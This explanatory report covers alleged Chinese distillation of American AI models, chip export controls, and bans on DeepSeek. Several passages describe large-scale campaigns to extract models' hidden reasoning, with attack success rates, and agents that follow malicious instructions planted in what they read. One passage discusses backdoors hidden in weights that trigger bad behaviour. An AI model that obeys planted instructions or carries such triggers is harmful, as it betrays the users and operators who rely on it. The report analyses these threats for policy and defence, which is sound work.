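On 29 January 2025, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled OpenAI's models. According to Mercer and colleagues, a White House adviser also claimed there was "substantial evidence" of this. Neither OpenAI nor the adviser published any evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to the House Select Committee on China and said DeepSeek was still trying to extract the abilities of OpenAI's models.

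Later that month, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Work by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer and understanding images |
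| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents and use of tools |

Anthropic bases its attributions mainly on network addresses and on data attached to the requests. It says these led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The case against MiniMax is the most detailed, because Anthropic noticed the traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

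The American government made similar accusations that September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory, names Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. It links DeepSeek's campaigns to the training of both V3 and R1, and calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

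On 30 September OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of running a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of this activity to Moonshot, gave no technical evidence for the link, and declined to share more, citing security reasons.

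The accused companies have mostly kept silent. None of the three had publicly answered Anthropic when TechInformed published its article, and Taboga wrote in October that Moonshot had neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3. But DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. It conceded that V3's training text came from the web and so included whatever AI-written text was already there. China's government threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

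Anthropic's accusation also drew a good deal of scorn. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, points out that Anthropic had agreed five months earlier to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against the three companies, and no court had examined the accusations by late October, according to Taboga. Any hypocrisy has no bearing on whether the accusations are true, but Anthropic's interest in the outcome matters because it competes with the companies it accuses and used the same post to argue for tighter chip controls.

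Chinese companies probably queried American models on a large scale. Two American laboratories and three federal agencies say they did, and Anthropic gave enough detail that it would be embarrassed if its account were false. The accusers have not shown how much of this data went into any released model, or how much worse that model would have been without it.

### Can copying explain the catching up?

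The accusers differ on how much Chinese progress depends on American models, and none of them gives a figure. Anthropic wrote that it depends on them "in significant part". A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China attributes much of China's apparent progress to extraction. The federal agencies use the strongest word, "core".

The claim looks weakest for R1. The text used to train V3's base model ran only to July 2024, before any leading reasoning model was on sale, and OpenAI never showed users o1's full reasoning. R1-Zero learned without any worked examples, and the Hong Kong group got the same kind of improvement without a teacher model. DeepSeek may still have used American models to make V3 a better assistant, and the agencies say it did. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the examples it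 used to distil R1 into small models, so they could have helped with particular skills but probably not much more.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that copying can go very far. A student trained on a teacher's work sees only the situations the teacher got into. When it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation for which it has no examples, and it is likely to make another. Taboga expresses this with a simple formula. If the student has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of departing from the teacher's path at each step, and the steps are independent, then the chance of at least one departure in a job of $T$ steps is

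$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

| Chance of a departure per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 91.8% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |

A student model that copies 99.5% of its teacher's steps perfectly looks almost as good as the teacher on a ten-step problem but nearly always goes off course on a 500-step one. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model practises in the situations its own mistakes create and learns to recover from them.

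The formula counts departures, though, and a student can recover from some of them. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of departing at each step and recovers nine times out of ten, so its chance of an unrecovered departure is 0.1% per step. Over 100 steps, it has a 63.4% chance of departing at least once but only a 9.5% chance of departing without recovering. Any competent laboratory would distil first, then use reinforcement learning to teach recovery. Much of what Anthropic describes, such as using Claude to grade answers, would help with the reinforcement learning. So the argument applies to pure imitation, which is probably not what the Chinese laboratories were doing.

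Many benchmark questions take only a few steps, so a distilled model can approach its teacher's scores without becoming nearly as good at long tasks. Taboga accepts this and adds that investors look at benchmark scores. Distillation could therefore have made Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they were.

K3's results partly fit that pattern. K3 got much less far than the strongest American models in the long simulated attack on a company network, but a laboratory with too few chips to do much reinforcement learning would have the same weakness even if it had copied no one. K3 also came second on long office tasks and first in blind comparisons of web-interface code. A model can surpass each of the models it imitates by learning from several, but it is unlikely to come first through imitation alone.

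Anything Moonshot gained from the campaign that OpenAI linked to it came too late to do much for K3, which weakens one popular account of the model. OpenAI first noticed the campaign in the first week of July, and the busiest days came after K3's release on July 16. The campaign could have helped with K3.1 Pro in October. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came early enough to help K3, and they covered coding and agents, K3's best subjects. But every laboratory was working on those subjects in 2026 because customers pay for them.

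The strongest evidence for fast copying is in hacking ability. In July, K3 was far behind the American models at this. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that by September an American developer had found Zhipu's newest open model about as good at building complete attacks as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that Zhipu distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models while developing its own. Targeted distillation should produce a sudden jump in one narrow skill, but so should reinforcement learning, since a program can easily check whether an attack worked.

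Distillation has probably shortened China's lag, mainly by making the last stages of training faster and cheaper. It cannot explain V3's efficient design, R1's training method or base models good enough to learn from so few examples. It also cannot eliminate the lag, because a model has to exist before anyone can distill it.

### The defences of autumn 2026

American companies had already forbidden customers to train competing models on their outputs, and had been closing the accounts of those who did. In the autumn of 2026 they concentrated on protecting their models' reasoning. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI study that supports this choice. Models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on hacking tests than models trained on summaries of it, and kept that advantage after further reinforcement learning.

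Anthropic tightened the rules on how customers' software may store and reuse Claude's encrypted reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company began with accounts opened since 31 August, where it saw the most abuse, and extended the rules to every account with Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The change broke some honest developers' software, which they then had to modify.

Anthropic announced on 12 October that early evidence showed a 90% to 99% fall in the reasoning tokens that distillers were collecting, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true fall is smaller if some distillers have learned to avoid notice.

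OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on 20 November. In the company's own tests, automated attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate for attacks on reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. An attacker would now need about 500 attempts for each success of the first kind, up from about two. A large company may still be able to afford that, but 500 attempts are much easier to notice than two. webindia123 adds that OpenAI had been closing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

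These measures leave other routes open. Companies have to show customers the answers they pay for, and a competitor can train on answers alone, though less effectively. Data collected before the autumn is still usable. Martindale also points to the trade in other people's conversations with the models, which a provider cannot stop by watching its own accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that some American firms were helping to supply such training data.

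If Chinese development depended mainly on distillation, Chinese models should fall further behind once the defences had been in place for a while. The American lead on the Intelligence Index did grow between late October and early December, but that was because American companies released stronger models, most of which had been in training long before. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not appear until 2027, and that Moonshot might take 12 months or longer between major models instead of about six. It links these possible delays to American limits on computing, which tightened at about the same time as the defences, so a slowdown in 2027 would not show which of the two had caused it.

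## What governments did: chip controls and limits on Chinese models

The United States has restricted chip sales to Chinese AI companies and banned their products from public offices. The chip controls were more than two years old when R1 came out, and the first limits on using DeepSeek came within days of Nvidia's record loss in market value.

### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chip in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. A year later BIS dropped the limit on link speed from its test, which brought the H800 under the controls,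 and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the A100 and H100 | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Licences for the H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Tighter |
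| May 2025 | Promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, with 15% of the revenue for the US government | Looser |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Case-by-case approval of the H200, over six times as powerful as the H20, with a 25% charge | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

Supporters of the looser rules argued that China would develop its own chips faster if it could not buy Nvidia's. But in 2025 China's internet regulator told large companies to stop buying some of the chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

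Until November 2026, the controls mostly restricted where chips could be shipped and did much less to limit remote use. A Chinese company that could not import H100s could rent time on them in another country.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule came during a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang, who co-founded the company and ran it for 33 years, resigned on 12 November. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces his resignation to a New York Times report about an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. According to the report, American intelligence believed that China had recruited her to spy on Huang, with whom she had a relationship. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (CBS News, 2026) reports that President Trump said the FBI was investigating their romantic and business ties.

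These are allegations, and the Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). Megaspeed said that it takes its duty to comply with American export controls "extremely seriously". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that the executive helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

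BIS filed the rule four days after Huang resigned. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, because BIS could hardly have written 132 pages in four days. Lawyers and companies had also expected some of the changes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

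According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, including those that take on such customers after buying the chips.

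"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large cluster between two buildings.

The threshold would cover V3's training run, which used 2,048 H800s, but not R1-Zero's, which used 512. A company renting 760 chips could still repeat V3's run in about five months instead of two. K3 activates nearly three times as many weights per token as V3, so training it on the same amount of text would take about fourteen months. The rule would therefore still allow experiments and small services but make training a leading model on rented chips very slow.

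Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the seller reports the sale. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to accept certain designers' orders for advanced chips. It formally cancels most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting some models' weights.

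The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that China had used such loopholes "for years". Morrison Foerster is more critical of one part, in which the firm thinks BIS makes contestable claims about whether earlier rentals were legal.

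### Do R1 and K3 show that the controls failed?

One side of this dispute argues that a shortage of chips forced Chinese engineers to become efficient, so the controls helped create the competitor they were meant to hold back. Taboga notes that technical commentators credited R1's low cost partly to ingenuity under export controls. V3's design provides direct evidence for this. DeepSeek worked hard to keep its chips busy while data moved between them, which helped more because the H800's links were slow.

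But slow links explain only some of the savings. Mixture of experts, 8-bit arithmetic and compressed attention save money on any chip, and DeepSeek built on ideas that American researchers had published before the controls existed. American laboratories, which had no such chip shortage, were also cutting their costs quickly. Scarcity may have made DeepSeek work harder on efficiency, but it had other reasons to do so.

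Efficiency also doesn't show that the controls failed. A laboratory with 100,000 chips can do more than an equally efficient one with 10,000. Amodei made this argument in January 2025, and DeepSeek's later conduct supports it. The company used its efficiency gains to build larger models, and in October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion, which it would not need if efficiency could replace computing power.

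Zhipu is better evidence that the controls failed. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Whatever chips it used, Zhipu was still able to release GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model in the world, seventeen months later.

Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese laboratories relied on chips the rules did not yet cover. This is largely true of R1. Nvidia could sell H800s to China until October 2023, and V3 came out 14 months later. R1 therefore tested only the first version of the controls, which had gaps. A ban on new sales also leaves existing chips in place, so its effect grows only as those chips age and rivals buy better ones.

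For K3 the argument is harder to check, because nobody outside Moonshot knows what chips it trained on. Renting chips abroad was possible throughout, and a Select Committee report in November alleged that China also uses smuggling networks and fraud, according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026). If Moonshot got its chips in any of these ways, the controls leaked, which is also a kind of failure, and supporters cannot blame leaks for every strong Chinese model while still claiming that the rules were working.

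Moonshot's shortage of capacity after K3's release is consistent with chip controls constraining Chinese companies, but it is weak evidence on its own. A start-up in any country can run short of chips when its product suddenly becomes popular, and Anthropic, which faced no controls, had to buy expensive short-term computing that same quarter. MiniMax's complaint about computing power five months later is slightly stronger evidence because it concerned a model's quality, not a rush of customers. So is the move by Zhipu and MiniMax to large clusters of Chinese-made chips, since they would have less reason to use those chips if they could freely buy Nvidia's best.

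Du's data suggest otherwise. A serious shortage should raise the price of computing in China, but he found no significant difference between what American and Chinese developers pay per unit. His records run only to early 2026 and come mostly from what developers disclose, so they could miss a shortage that caused delays or smaller models.

The capability lag doesn't settle the question either. It has stayed between four and eight months since early 2025, but nobody knows what it would have been with free trade in chips. The controls most likely reduced how much computing Chinese laboratories could do for customers and in reinforcement learning, and did much less to stop them from producing one very good model. That would also explain why K3 did best on benchmarks and worst at serving its customers.

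The controls also have a drawback for the United States. Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon are growing fast, and Chinese laboratories that adapt their software to domestic chips are less likely to return to Nvidia.

### Bans on DeepSeek

Governments quickly restricted DeepSeek's app. Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that around 30 January 2025 the US House of Representatives told staff not to install it on official devices. NASA followed on 31 January. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from all federal government systems on 4 February, and South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers the same month.

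Texas, New York and Virginia also restricted DeepSeek by executive action, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed laws covering other Chinese models as well, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A Senate bill, S.765, would require executive agencies to remove DeepSeek. It covers only applications from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from companies High-Flyer owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*.

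The Czech Republic barred its public administration from using DeepSeek's products in July 2025, after a warning from the national cybersecurity agency. The agency made an exception for DeepSeek's open models if their code could be inspected and they ran only on local machines, with no contact with the company's servers. Most other early bans did not clearly distinguish these locally run models from DeepSeek's other products.

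The United States took much longer to order a ban across its civilian agencies. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security published the order on 20 October 2026, though the order is dated 24 July, eight days after K3's release. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, but they can ask for exceptions. The order does not cover national security systems.

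The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so a contractor cannot avoid it by running DeepSeek's weights on an American server. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek. The order does not name Moonshot, Zhipu or Alibaba, which had all released models that rivalled or beat DeepSeek's by the time it appeared.

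The No Adversarial AI Act would fill that gap by banning federal systems from using AI from any foreign adversary. It had not passed by 19 October, when its sponsor, Moolenaar, used the words "if passed" in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

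### The company's service and the company's weights

How much a ban achieves depends on how the buyer uses the model.

| | Chinese company's own app or API | American host runs the weights | Buyer runs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the buyer's data | The Chinese company | The host | Nobody else |
| Who can cut off the current version | The Chinese company | The host | Nobody |
| Flaws or bias trained into the model | Possible | Possible | Possible |
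| Need for China to release the next version | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first kind of use is easy to argue against because Chinese law can make the company share its customers' data with state intelligence. Government offices have plenty of other chatbots, so they lose little from a ban.

Running the weights locally removes this risk but not the risks trained into the model. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated more of the Chinese government's misleading claims than the American models did. A company whose agent reads customers' emails would face the problem of malicious instructions even if it ran the model on its own servers. Extra safeguards can reduce this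 problem, but the company has to know it needs them.

A deliberately hidden flaw would be more serious, since a model could behave normally in tests and badly when given a particular trigger. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has planted one in a released model. The risk remains mainly because nobody can reliably search trillions of weights for such a flaw, whichever country the model comes from.

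American export laws cannot recall a model's weights once a developer publishes them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No government could have an open model like K3 switched off worldwide, as happened to two closed models in June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. It has since put its Fable line back on sale.

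### The House report and its remedies

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation that names six Chinese companies but imposes no legal duties. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China went further in a report on 20 November, which followed their inquiries at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere.

The two chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, a congressional committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think the models will be harder to remove.

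Renamed models are indeed hard to trace, but the comparison with Huawei is less convincing on how hard it is to switch. A carrier has to send workers up a mast to replace a radio, while a company that buys model access by the token can often switch in days. Replacing a model that a company has retrained on its own data takes longer. The chairmen say it can take months, but replacing Huawei's equipment took years.

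The report contains 12 recommendations in five groups. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names five of them:

- an American programme to produce open-weight models;
- a standard for recording where a model comes from;
- an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product;
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure;
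- systematic testing of Chinese models.

The other measures include sharing information about threats, penalizing companies that extract American models' abilities, and working with allies. The committees do not propose banning ordinary companies from using Chinese models.

Their broader fear is that software across the economy, the government and the defence industry could come to rely on models "shaped by PRC [People's Republic of China] strategic objectives", according to their warning to Anysphere, quoted in MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to get a lower price.

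A list of the models inside each product looks like the most useful of these proposals. It would cost companies little, and without it nobody can enforce a ban on federal contractors using certain models or warn users when researchers find a flaw in a particular model.

In the report's most alarming example, hackers breached several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. Public reports say the hackers used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Such an attack can hit a bank whether or not it uses DeepSeek itself. Limits on who may buy Chinese models do not stop attackers from downloading them, so banks need better defences.

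### What a wider ban would cost

An industry letter in July 2026 argued for open weights, and the economic case for them is strong. Free models let small companies build products without a supplier's permission, researchers inspect what they use, and any customer credibly threaten to leave a closed provider.

Suppose a company runs an assistant that handles 80,000 conversations a day, as Airbnb's does, and each one uses 5,000 tokens of new input and 500 of output. At late-2026 prices, DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost about $835 a day, GPT-5.6 Luna $128 and GPT-6.2 Astra $4,800. If a ban on Chinese models forced the company to switch from DeepSeek, it would save money if Luna did the job well enough, but its bill could rise almost sixfold if the work needed a better model.

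That calculation leaves out the effect on American prices. OpenAI made Luna so cheap during a price war in which Chinese models were an important force, and a general ban would remove some of that competition. A ban limited to government and critical infrastructure would not, because most buyers could still switch to Chinese models. This is the best argument for keeping the restrictions narrow.

More American open models would reduce the conflict between price and security. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans asked Trump to support low-cost American models. The leading laboratories have little reason to pay for such models, so an American programme would probably need public money, the kind of support that the committees criticise in China.

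### Beijing's own limits

China also restricts AI that crosses its borders. Since August 2023, companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on its output and register it with the state if it could sway public opinion. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models there. Officially, then, Chinese customers lack the choice American customers have between the two countries' models.

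The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. China's list of controlled exports already gives it a legal way to do so. In 2020 it added the kind of recommendation technology behind TikTok to the list, which complicated American attempts to force a sale of the app. A similar entry for AI could require a laboratory to get permission before publishing a model's weights.

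Such a limit would work against the government's aim of spreading Chinese open models, since developers abroad build on them largely because they expect new ones to follow. Beijing might instead let laboratories publish small or older models and keep the best ones closed, much as OpenAI does with gpt-oss. Foreign users would keep the weights they had, but at the current pace of progress a year-old model would be a poor substitute for a new one. American laboratories would then face less competition on price.
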